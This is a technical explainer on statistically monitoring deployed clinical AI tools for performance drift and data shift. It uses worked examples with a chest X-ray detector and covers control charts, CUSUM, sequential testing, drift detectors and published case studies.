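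The denominator is the 50 confirmed collapsed lungs. Complaints rarely come with one, since nobody files a report when the tool works. The denominator should include patients whose images never reached the tool. Otherwise a broken connection would remove failures from the count, and the tool would seem to improve.

The baseline is the validated miss rate of 8%, and the window is one calendar month. Choosing the window to fit a cluster someone has already noticed will exaggerate the problem. At 50 cases a month and a steady 8% miss rate, there is an 18% chance that at least one calendar month in a year has nine or more misses. The chance is higher if the window can start on any day.

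### Nine misses against an expected four

With n cases and a miss rate p, the expected number of misses is n × p, or 50 × 0.08 = 4. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(50 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 1.92

Nine misses are therefore 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The binomial formula gives the exact probability of nine or more misses. Here it applies to one run on each of 50 patients instead of many runs on one patient. The chance of nine misses is 1.10%, of ten 0.39%, of eleven 0.12%, and of twelve or more about 0.05%, so the chance of nine or more is about 1.7%.

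| Misses among 50 cases | Chance if the miss rate is 8% | Chance if it has doubled to 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 10% | 71% |
| 8 or more | 4.4% | 56% |
| 9 or more | 1.7% | 41% |
| 10 or more | 0.6% | 27% |
| 11 or more | 0.2% | 17% |

The 1.7% is the probability of nine or more misses in a month if the miss rate is still 8%. It is not the probability that chance explains the bad month, which also depends on how often the rate rises. If the rate had doubled in one month out of 50 and stayed at 8% in the rest, only about a third of the months with nine or more misses would be months with a doubled rate, and the others would be bad luck. Nine misses therefore justify an investigation, but it may find nothing wrong.

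The team also has to decide how large a rise matters, because with enough cases even a rise from 8% to 8.3% would be statistically significant. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a tolerated drop in performance into the test, so an alarm means the drop is probably larger than the clinicians were willing to accept. If the hospital tolerates a miss rate of up to 10%, the month looks much less unusual, because the chance of nine or more misses at that rate is 5.8%.

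### The worst of twenty hospitals

The manufacturer sees this month differently from the hospital. If it supplies 20 hospitals, each with 50 cases a month, and the miss rate is 8% everywhere, the chance that at least one of them has nine or more misses in a given month is

1 − (1 − 0.017)²⁰ ≈ 29%

Even if the tool never changes, about four of the 240 hospital-months in a year will have nine or more misses. In most months, the hospital with the most misses will have at least eight, twice the expected number. A manufacturer that investigates the hospital with the most misses each month will therefore open investigations even when the tool hasn't changed.

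A simple correction divides the acceptable false-alarm probability by the number of comparisons. Keeping the chance of any false alarm among 20 hospitals below 5% means allowing each hospital a 0.25% chance, so an alarm requires eleven misses. But a hospital whose miss rate had really doubled would reach eleven only 17% of the time. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. These methods suit a manufacturer that monitors many hospitals, types of patient and measures at once and can investigate a few false alarms.

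Hospital size also distorts the comparison. Even when the tool works equally well at two hospitals, one with ten cases a month will show a miss rate of 20% or more in about 19% of months, and one with 50 cases a month will do so in 0.6%. A league table of miss rates will therefore usually have small hospitals at the top, and probably at the bottom too. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* makes the same point about German-style quality comparisons between hospitals, where patient numbers vary greatly.

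Fresh data are the best remedy for selection bias. If the manufacturer noticed the hospital because of its bad month, it needs later cases for an unbiased test. The next 50 would work, because nobody chose them for their results. If the miss rate is still 8%, there is only a 4.4% chance that they include eight or more misses.

### The Shewhart chart

A team can make this comparison every month with a control chart. A Shewhart chart has a centre line at the expected value and control limits, usually three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a special cause. Woodall, a statistician who reviewed control charts in health care, separates the work into two phases. The team first checks that past data are stable and estimates the baseline from them, then compares new data with that baseline.

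For the X-ray tool, the upper limit is 4 + 3 × 1.92 = 9.75 misses. Nine misses are inside it, so the chart gives no signal, although ten would have. The lower limit would be negative, so the chart could never signal an improvement from a single month. When the number of cases varies, it is better to plot the miss rate, with limits at

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The upper limit is then 19.5% in a month with 50 cases and 16.1% in a month with 100.

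*Plotting basic control charts* (Mohammed, 2008) states that a stable process crosses three-standard-deviation limits about once in 370 points if the data are normally distributed and the limits are exactly right. Half of those crossings are at the upper limit. Small counts of rare events are not normally distributed, and the X-ray chart would give a false alarm about once in 177 months. That is roughly four times the rate a normal distribution gives for the upper limit, but still only once in almost 15 years.

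The chart is slow, however. If the miss rate doubled to 16%, each month would have a 27% chance of reaching ten misses, so the average wait for a signal would be 3.7 months, or 184 patients with a collapsed lung. Feng and colleagues recommend Shewhart charts for isolated errors and other methods for lasting changes, which show up only in a sequence of observations. In a Shewhart chart with this single rule, each month is tested separately, so six months with seven misses each would all stay inside the limits, even though 42 misses among 300 cases is far above the expected 24.

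### The cumulative-sum chart

The simplest way to use the whole sequence is to add up observed minus expected misses, case by case. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe this method for surgeons who track their complications, and point out that a run of good results can hide a run of bad ones. If the X-ray tool was expected to miss four cases a month but missed three a month for six months, the total would be −6, and a month with nine misses would only raise it to −1.

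A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero. The team picks the normal miss rate θ₀ and a higher rate θ₁ that it wants to detect. After each case i, it updates the score S:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + W_i)

W_i = ln(θ₁ / θ₀) if the tool missed the case

W_i = ln((1 − θ₁) / (1 − θ₀)) if the tool flagged it

Each weight is the logarithm of how many times as likely that result is at the higher miss rate as at the normal one. For a rise from 8% to 16%, a miss adds ln(0.16 / 0.08) = 0.693 and a flagged case subtracts 0.091, so about eight flagged cases cancel one miss. A typical month at 16% raises the score by 1.7, while a typical month at the normal 8% would lower it by 1.4 if the score had no floor.

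The chart gives a signal when the score reaches a control limit, h. Cordier and colleagues explain that the team can calculate h, take it from published tables or find it by simulation, and that each choice fixes two average run lengths. One is the average number of cases between false alarms when nothing has changed, and the other is the average number before a signal once the rate has risen. For the X-ray tool, a standard approximation gives roughly these figures:

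| Limit h | Average interval between false alarms | Average delay after the miss rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 750 cases (15 months) | 66 cases |
| 4 | 2,300 cases (almost 4 years) | 94 cases |
| 5 | 6,400 cases (almost 11 years) | 123 cases |

The month with nine misses would raise the score from zero to about 2.5, or a little higher if many of the misses came late in the month. That score is below all three limits, though a second month like it would raise the score to about 5. Six months with seven misses each, which would not trigger the Shewhart chart, would raise the score to 5.6.

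Charts should have the same false-alarm rate if they are to be compared fairly. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) compared four types this way, by the number of patients treated before a signal. With a limit of about 5.3, the CUSUM chart has as few false alarms as the Shewhart chart and detects a doubling after about 132 cases instead of 184. The hospital can also update the score after every patient, without waiting for the month to end.

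The trade-off also appears in tests on clinical data. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, introduced an artificial shift into each of 48 simulated monitoring runs covering 16 diseases. At the lowest limit, the CUSUM chart detected 41 of the shifts and gave 59 false alarms. Doubling the limit cut the false alarms to 11, but the chart detected 38 shifts and its median delay rose from zero to two monitoring windows. The 59 false alarms came from 11 of the 48 runs, so an average false-alarm rate can hide a few charts that give repeated false alarms.

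The choice of θ₁ affects the result. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) tracked newborns in poor condition with a chart tuned to a 50% rise in the odds. Such a chart detects small rises sooner than one tuned to a doubling, and large rises later. In *CGR-CUSUM*, Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) warn that most charts of this kind for survival data require the user to specify the increase beforehand, and that a wrong guess can lead to false alerts. A hospital that doesn't know how large a rise to expect can run two charts tuned to different sizes, as long as it allows for the extra false alarms.

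### Why repeated looks need their own methods

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If a team runs a 5% test on new data every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if the tool has no problem. If it instead retests all the accumulated data after every patient, a false alarm becomes almost certain in the long run.

Sequential methods set their limits with the repeated looks in mind. A CUSUM chart does this through the average interval between false alarms. A newer approach, testing by betting, limits the probability that a false alarm ever happens. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the miss rate is 8%. To detect a doubling, the tester doubles the money after each miss and multiplies it by 0.913 after each flagged case. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because

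0.08 × 2 + 0.92 × 0.913 = 1

Someone who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20. If a team treats a balance of 20 as an alarm, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often it checks. After nine misses and 41 flagged cases, the balance is 2⁹ × 0.913⁴¹ ≈ 12.3. This is below 20, so the month doesn't reach the 5% level for a team that may check at any time, although it was a 1.7% event for a team that planned a single check.

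The CUSUM weights are the logarithms of the multipliers, so the two methods differ only in that CUSUM has a floor. Without a floor, a year of normal performance would typically shrink the balance to less than a ten-millionth of a unit, and a new problem would take a long time to show. The CUSUM chart would detect that problem sooner, but it will eventually give a false alarm. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) cites several recent extensions of sequential testing to deployed models, including work by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) that allows for delayed labels.

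### When the baseline is uncertain

These calculations treat 8% as exact, but the manufacturer estimated it from a sample. If the validation study had found 32 misses in 400 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 11%. The probability of nine or more misses in a month is 0.3% if the true rate is 6%, but 9%, or about one month in eleven, if it is 11%. Before treating nine misses as strong evidence, the hospital should ask how many confirmed cases the manufacturer used to estimate the baseline.

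The hospital could also estimate a baseline from its own past data. Sibanda and Sibanda did this, using births from 2001 to 2004 to monitor those of 2005. A local baseline reflects local patients and staff, but it also includes any problem that was there from the start. If the tool had missed 16% of collapsed lungs at this hospital since it was installed, a chart with a local baseline would show a stable process. It's safer to compare the local baseline with the validated one before using it.

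Patients also differ in risk. The X-ray tool misses 5% of cases on fixed scanners and 20% on portable ones, so a month with many portable images should have more misses. A risk-adjusted CUSUM chart gives each case its own expected probability, p_i. To detect a doubling of the odds (the odds being p / (1 − p)), the weights become

W_i = ln(2 / (1 + p_i)) for a miss

W_i = −ln(1 + p_i) for a flagged case

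A miss on a fixed scanner now adds 0.64 and a miss on a portable one adds 0.51, because misses are expected more often on portable scanners. A flagged case subtracts 0.05 on a fixed scanner and 0.18 on a portable one.

Adjustment can also conceal harm. If the hospital moved most of its X-rays to portable scanners, the model would miss more collapsed lungs, but the adjusted chart would show no signal because the expected rate would rise too. The hospital should therefore keep an unadjusted chart as well. A signal on the unadjusted chart alone suggests that the mix of scanners has changed, while a signal on both charts suggests a change in something other than the mix.

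### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Every chart of misses depends on someone finding out which patients had a collapsed lung. The tool is meant to get radiologists to read flagged images first, so they confirm flagged cases sooner than missed ones. A month's miss rate will therefore look too low on the last day of the month and rise as late diagnoses come in. The hospital can avoid a false trend by calculating each month's rate after the same delay, for example 30 days after the month ends.

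Some outcomes take much longer to observe. For a tool that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, Feng and colleagues suggest also monitoring how well it predicts survival at five days. The earlier outcome is less relevant, but it can give a warning weeks sooner.

A hospital can also save time by having a language model extract the diagnoses from radiology reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system that does this and warns that the extracted labels contain errors. Even a low error rate can distort the results when a condition is rare. Suppose a hospital takes 5,000 chest X-rays in a month, 50 of which show a collapsed lung, and the language model wrongly labels 1% of the others as collapsed lungs. The X-ray tool will correctly have flagged almost none of these roughly 50 false cases, but they will count as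 misses and raise the apparent miss rate from 8% to about 54%. A radiologist should therefore check every apparent miss before it enters the chart.

If the hospital checks only the images that the tool flagged, it can learn what share of alarms were correct, but it can't estimate the miss rate, because the missed cases are all among the unflagged images. Checking a random sample of the unflagged images solves this in principle. If the hospital checks one in ten, each miss it finds represents ten. But of the nine misses in the bad month, it would find only 0.9 on average, and it would have a 39% chance of finding none. To get a usable monthly figure, the hospital has to check many more images or combine several months.

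Treatment can also make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. When the tool that Feng and colleagues imagine predicts low blood pressure, staff may give fluids or drugs that keep the patient's blood pressure normal. Feng and colleagues note that the more effective a tool was, the faster its performance would seem to decline. The cleanest solution is to withhold the predictions for a random group of patients, but this may be unethical. Statistical corrections are also available, but they depend on assumptions that would have to hold continuously. The X-ray tool is less affected, because treating a collapsed lung does not erase it from the image.

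### Control charts in radiology departments

Few hospitals use these methods. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. Most of their AI projects were not yet fully in clinical use. They most often monitored AI by comparing its results with radiology reports by hand, after the fact. Statistical monitoring was much rarer. Some hospitals relied on staff to record the errors they noticed. Busy staff did this inconsistently, so the count could change because different people were on duty. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

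In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested an automated monitoring system on past chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts, 898 images from one and 564 from the other. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The system ran two commercial AI products and kept a separate CUSUM chart, adjusted for age and sex, for each abnormality they reported. The charts were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a product would report the abnormality. The team simulated 5,000 stable sequences for each chart and set the limits so that about 5% of them would give a false alarm.

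Most charts stayed within their limits. One product began reporting a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the centre of the chest. These four signals aren't enough to tell whether either product got worse, because the charts tracked what the products reported, not whether the reports were correct. A change in the patients could have caused the same signals. Luis and colleagues also didn't correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each chart, 80 charts of stable products would give four signals on average.

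The results come from only one trust because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers went to collect the second trust's data after that limit had passed.

FAMOS also tracked whether human readers accepted the products' findings. At the second trust, agreement rose from about 70% to over 80% over ten sessions in a statistical model that combined four readers, but none of their individual CUSUM charts crossed its limits. These results are compatible because a small trend that is detectable in 720 decisions can be too weak to detect in one reader's 180. Without correct answers for comparison, the rise could mean that the readers had come to rely on the products too much, or that they had learned when to trust them.

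A radiology department at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has a longer record from daily practice. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the department monitors 17 algorithms that it developed and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Its control charts mostly track simple counts, such as how often each algorithm ran and how often radiologists acted on the results. The department sets the charts' limits from earlier years' counts.

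These counts need no confirmed diagnoses, and they helped uncover several real faults. The weekly runs of two algorithms fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description that the scanner attached to its images, so the software no longer sent them to the algorithm. In the other, an infrastructure change had cut the algorithm off, and the department retired it because a similar one was already available. A third chart showed a sudden peak in use because one new user was clicking on the wrong results.

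The department also found a pattern in failures that had seemed unrelated in the individual error reports. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing, so specialists had to do the work by hand, which raised the median time from 19 to 44 minutes. The team compared a year of failures with a year of successes and found that most of the failures came from a new type of CT scanner. Further analysis traced them to large images and thin slices. The department stopped sending such images to the algorithm while it developed a new version.

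The Mayo account shows that control charts can find broken connections and misuse quickly. It gives less evidence that they can find wrong diagnoses, because the charts track how often an algorithm runs, and it could make more mistakes while running as often as usual. Cook and colleagues also don't report how many signals were false, so other hospitals can't estimate the workload from their experience.

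### Counting reports without counting procedures

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device. Reuters reported that FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years the device was on sale before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterward. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most allegedly after the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations.

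Chance alone can't explain the increase. At the earlier rate of eight reports in three years, we would expect about 11 in the next four, and a stable process with an average of 11 would practically never produce 100. But we can't identify the cause from the count alone. If surgeons used the device nine times as often after 2021, the risk per operation could have stayed about the same. Hospitals may also have become more willing to report problems, or one operation may have led to several reports. A software fault, in the AI or in another part of the update, could also explain the increase.

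Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and the device in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation where an adverse event occurred. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the device, its AI technology and any alleged injuries. FDA's reports may be incomplete and are not meant to establish causes, so they can neither prove nor rule out such a connection.

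An investigator would need the number of operations in each period to turn the reports into rates. To learn whether the AI was responsible, they would also need the software version and settings used in each operation, including those that went well. Surgeons who still used the old software after 2021 would be the most useful comparison, because the same publicity and reporting habits would have affected them and the surgeons using the new software.

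## Detecting changes in inputs and outcomes

The nine misses were hard to interpret because a month brings only 50 confirmed cases and the tool misses few of them. The scanner records are easier to interpret. Of the 50 patients, staff imaged 30 with portable scanners. In the validation study the share was 20%, so the hospital would have expected 10, with a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 2.83

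Thirty is 7.1 standard deviations above 10, and by the binomial formula, the probability of a count that high is less than one in a billion. The miss count was only 2.6 standard deviations above its expected value. Even if the manufacturer had estimated the 20% from 400 cases, allowing for that uncertainty would lower the 7.1 only to 6.2.

The hospital's cases therefore differ from the validation cases. A higher rate of collapsed lung can't be the whole reason, because a change in that rate alone wouldn't alter the mix of scanners among the confirmed cases. The hospital should also check its earlier months. If 60% of its cases always came from portable scanners, the validation study never matched this hospital, but the scanners can't be the reason this month was worse than the last.

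### Testing one variable at a time

The scanner comparison is a simple two-sample test, which compares old data with new data and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. For a variable with several categories, such as hospital ward, investigators usually use the chi-squared test, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

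For a numerical variable such as age, they can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. It compares the share of patients below each age in the two sets and takes the largest gap. If 30% of the validation patients and 45% of the hospital's patients were under 50, the gap at that age would be 15 percentage points. With 400 validation patients and 50 new ones, a gap has to exceed about 20 points to be significant at the 5% level. With 4,000 patients in each set, a gap of about 3 points is enough.

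These tests are easy to explain, but they work only if someone has recorded the variable that changed. Testing many variables produces more false alarms, just as monitoring many hospitals does. The KS test is also weak when a fault affects few cases, since a fault that ruins 2% of the images can produce a gap of at most 2 percentage points.

Single-variable tests also miss changes in how variables relate to each other. Rotalinti and colleagues give the relation between age and obesity as an example. A hospital could have as many elderly patients and as many obese patients as before, but far more who are both, and separate tests of age and obesity would detect no change. Feng and colleagues recommend multivariate methods for this, such as Hotelling's T², which measures how far a case is from the average, accounting for how the variables usually vary together.

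T² can also flag individual unusual images. In the British chest X-ray study, Luis and colleagues used an image model to turn each of 898 X-rays into a list of numbers, reduced each list to 27 numbers, and flagged 78 images. They report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, most often poor positioning, although their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78. The number of flagged images is not evidence of a shift, because the researchers compared the images with one another and set the threshold so that slightly under 10% would exceed it, whatever the images looked like.

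### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

An investigator who doesn't know what changed can look for it by training a domain classifier. The investigator labels the validation images "old" and the hospital's images "new", trains the classifier on half of the images to predict the label, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If there are equal numbers of old and new images, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. An accuracy well above that means the two sets differ in some way the classifier has learned.

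Suppose the classifier learned only to label portable images as new and fixed ones as old. It would be right for 60% of the hospital's cases and 80% of the validation cases, or 70% overall. On 25 held-out cases from each source, that is 2.8 standard deviations better than guessing. Testing scanner type directly gave a difference of 7.1 standard deviations, so an investigator who suspects a particular variable should test it directly.

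*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a detector of this kind for a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The detector applies a KS test to the probabilities from a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. When the images suddenly came from another manufacturer's equipment, the p-value fell from 0.41 to below 0.001. The signal was weaker after a switch to images from the emergency department, with a p-value of 0.05. The tube model performed worse on the new images in every case.

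A domain classifier can also tell new images from old ones by a difference that doesn't affect diagnosis. For example, if the hospital starts printing the date in a different corner of its images, the classifier's accuracy could approach 100%. A radiologist should therefore look at the images the classifier most confidently labels as new. Accuracy near 50% is only weak evidence that the images haven't changed, because a better classifier or a larger sample might still find a difference.

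### Kernel distances for images and text

Kernel distances don't require training a classifier on the new data. A kernel k is a function that measures how similar two cases are, with values near 1 for almost identical cases and near 0 for very different ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

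For example, a simple kernel could equal 1 if two cases came from the same type of scanner and 0 if they didn't. Two random validation cases match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two of the hospital's cases match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. One case from each set matches with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32. It would be zero if both sets had the same mix of scanners.

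Real samples always differ a little. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the investigator shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates the distance after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

For images and text, a neural network first turns each item into a list of numbers, called features, and the kernel compares the lists. Feng and colleagues suggest this conversion for clinical notes as well as images, so the hospital with the language-model summariser could compare this month's notes with those it used for validation. The result depends on which details the features preserve. A network that condenses a whole chest X-ray may discard the thin line that marks a small collapsed lung, and the test would miss any change in that line. With notes, a new template could make the distance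 large even if the medical content were the same. MMD is also a single number, so it doesn't show what has changed.

### Estimating outcome rates from the model's outputs

Investigators can also use the model's outputs to estimate how common a condition has become. Let π be the share of patients who have a collapsed lung, t the share of those patients that the tool flags, and f the share of other patients that it flags by mistake. The share of all images that the tool flags, q, is then

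q = π × t + (1 − π) × f

and solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (t − f)

The X-ray tool's validated t is 92%. Suppose f is 2% and, as before, 50 of the month's 5,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung. The tool should flag 46 of the 50 and about 99 of the others, 145 in total. If it flags 190 instead, q is 3.8%, and the formula gives π = (3.8 − 2) / (92 − 2) = 2%, or 100 patients with a collapsed lung. For a model with several possible diagnoses, the investigator writes one such equation for each diagnosis and solves them together.

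The formula is correct only for a pure outcome-rate shift, which leaves t and f unchanged. If a new scanner setting had raised the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.9%, the tool would also flag about 190 images, even though the number of patients with a collapsed lung would still be 50. This hospital already has reason to doubt the assumption, because its portable scanners make t lower than 92%. The estimate is also imprecise when the condition is rare. In an ordinary month with 50 true cases, chance variation in the number of flags could put the estimate anywhere from about 24 to 76.

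### Why concept shift requires correct answers

All these methods use only the model's inputs and the outputs it calculates from them. They can therefore miss a concept shift, which changes the correct answers and can leave the inputs unchanged. Suppose the hospital's radiologists begin to confirm slight collapses that they used to leave out of their reports. The tool now misses more confirmed cases, but the images and the tool's outputs are the same as before, so every test described so far gives the result it would have given without the change. A larger sample or a better test would not help, because the change isn't in the data being tested.

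Feng and colleagues give a similar warning about scores that show how heavily a model relies on each input. If the average score for a variable rises, the variable's values have changed, but it may have become less useful for predicting the outcome.

An investigator needs correct answers to identify a concept shift, but they are not enough. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that shifts in inputs or outcome rates can produce the same fall in performance. The investigator also has to compare the correct answers for similar inputs, for example by refitting the model on new data and checking whether the relation between input and answer has changed. The hospital can check more directly by having its radiologists re-read a sample of the validation images without seeing the original diagnoses. If they confirm collapses in images that the manufacturer counted as normal, they are using a different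 standard from the one in the validation study.

### The surge in sepsis alerts

In spring 2020, American hospitals faced a sudden change in a model's outputs without knowing whether those outputs were right. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many of them used, alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient was admitted, because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems:

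| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35%, yet the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues think this can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. The absence of healthier patients can't explain the whole increase. If every patient who would have set off an alert had stayed, the earlier 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would be 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect sicker patients, such as those admitted with COVID-19.

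The inputs had clearly shifted, but we can't tell from the counts whether the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, though it was measured in a separate validation study. More patients may have had sepsis. COVID-19 may also have produced signs that used to indicate bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. Even accurate alerts might have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infections. Rotalinti and colleagues note that an input shift can push many more patients over an alarm threshold even when a model still ranks patients correctly.

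Michigan could pause the alerts before determining the cause because even correct alerts can overwhelm nurses, but a hospital would have needed to know the cause to repair the model.

### Harmless shifts and missed ones

A change in the data can be real and have almost no effect on failures. Suppose the share of portable images rose from 20% to 22%. Among 5,000 images, that is a rise of 3.5 standard deviations, so a monthly test would flag it. If the mix among confirmed cases changed by the same amount, the miss rate would rise from 8% to 8.3%, which is too small to matter. The data also change with the seasons, so a hospital that compares January with July will mostly detect seasonal differences. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected seasonal pattern and monitoring only departures from it.

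*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested several drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. One used MMD to compare image features, another used it to compare the outputs of a model that looks for 14 findings, and a third combined features and outputs. The researchers also tracked the model's AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with a finding higher than a random one without it.

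When COVID-19 arrived, the combined detector found the change after a delay, while the AUROC hardly moved. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor indicator of changes in the data. They are right, but the stable AUROC also suggests that the shift had little effect on how well the model did the task it was built for. It doesn't rule out harm from overlooking COVID-19, because the correct answers came from a program that extracted the same 14 findings from radiology reports. COVID-19 was not among them, so missing it would not have lowered the AUROC.

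Kore and colleagues then created artificial shifts by replacing part of a 4,000-image sample with images from one group of patients. The combined detector found the change when 5% of the sample was replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients aged 65 and over it needed 30%. Part of the difference is due to the groups' starting shares. Young patients were only 6% of the population, so replacing 5% nearly doubled their share, while replacing 30% raised the share of older patients only from 62% to 73%. But the detectors were also better at finding extra inpatients (57% of the population) than extra outpatients (19%). The researchers couldn't explain this, and they warn that such detectors may protect some groups less well than others.

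Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 500 images, the combined detector never found an increase in the share of men, even when added men made up half the sample. With 4,000 images, it found the increase once added men made up 40% of the sample. The X-ray hospital would need about 24 days to collect 4,000 images, and a small clinic might need many months.

Kore and colleagues recommend measuring performance again after detecting a shift, especially when correct answers are slow or expensive to get. A detected shift can also show that an audit's mix of cases is out of date. If the X-ray hospital checked 40 fixed-scanner cases and 10 portable ones every month to match the validation study, it would keep finding a miss rate near 8% even after it began using portable scanners for most patients.

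In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) later found shifts that coincided with worse predictions. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. After trying several detectors on artificial shifts, they chose MMD on the model's outputs. At one hospital, the detector found changes in the number of blood tests staff ordered for heart failure (BNP) and blood clots (D-dimer). Both changes coincided with worse predictions for some groups, including a fall of 0.12 in the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease. They compared many diagnostic groups, so chance may have exaggerated the largest falls.

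The same detector gave no signal when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test, which measures damage to the heart. It also found no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a moving 14-day window. A problem that lasts a few weeks can go undetected in a long comparison period, while a short window may contain too few patients for the detector to find it.

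### Testing only for harmful shift

Some tests ignore harmless shifts by design. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether a model's risk has risen by more than a tolerated amount. Risk here means the average loss per case, for example the error rate. The investigator calculates an upper bound on the original risk from validation data, then updates a lower bound on the current risk as correct answers arrive. The alarm condition is

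lower bound on current risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance

The lower bound allows for repeated looks, as testing by betting does. The investigator doesn't have to assume any particular kind of shift.

If the X-ray tool's 8% came from 400 validation cases, its upper bound would be about 11%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the lower bound on the hospital's miss rate would have to exceed 13% for an alarm. Nine misses in 50 cases give a lower bound of about 9%, even before allowing for repeated looks, so there would be no alarm yet. Larger increases are quicker to detect. In a 2023 analysis of a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* also found that the expected delay falls as the increase in risk grows.

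Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested whether distorted images increased its errors by 10%. Of the distortions, only moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to the human eye. They also tested a model that gives a set of possible labels for photographs, and only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently made it leave out the correct label. People who judge a shift's harm by how different the images look can therefore be badly wrong.

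The method needs the correct answers for at least some cases, so it can't give a warning until errors have accumulated. A test on the inputs could flag the change in scanners before anyone had confirmed an error. If the data keep changing, the method tests the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of low risk can hide a recent rise. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and acting on the first alarm from any of them.

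### Separating input shift from concept shift

An alarm about higher risk doesn't identify the kind of shift that caused it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to both raise an alarm and identify the kind of shift. For each new case, it measures how far the model's prediction was from the correct answer and calculates the share of earlier cases with an error at least as large. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. As in testing by betting, the method bets imaginary money that the shares will depart from this even spread, and a large balance triggers an alarm.

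In its basic form, this procedure also raises alarms for harmless input shifts. WATCH therefore uses a domain classifier to estimate weights that make the earlier cases resemble the new ones. At the X-ray hospital, portable images make up 60% of cases, against 20% in validation, so each earlier portable case would count three times. Fixed images make up 40%, against 80%, so each earlier fixed case would count as half a case. Extra misses on portable images would then no longer be surprising.

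A second chart follows the inputs alone, and the investigator reads the two together:

| Input chart | Weighted error chart | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | No signal | Mild input shift that weighting can correct |
| Signal | Signal | Input shift too large for weighting to correct |
| No signal | Signal | Concept shift |

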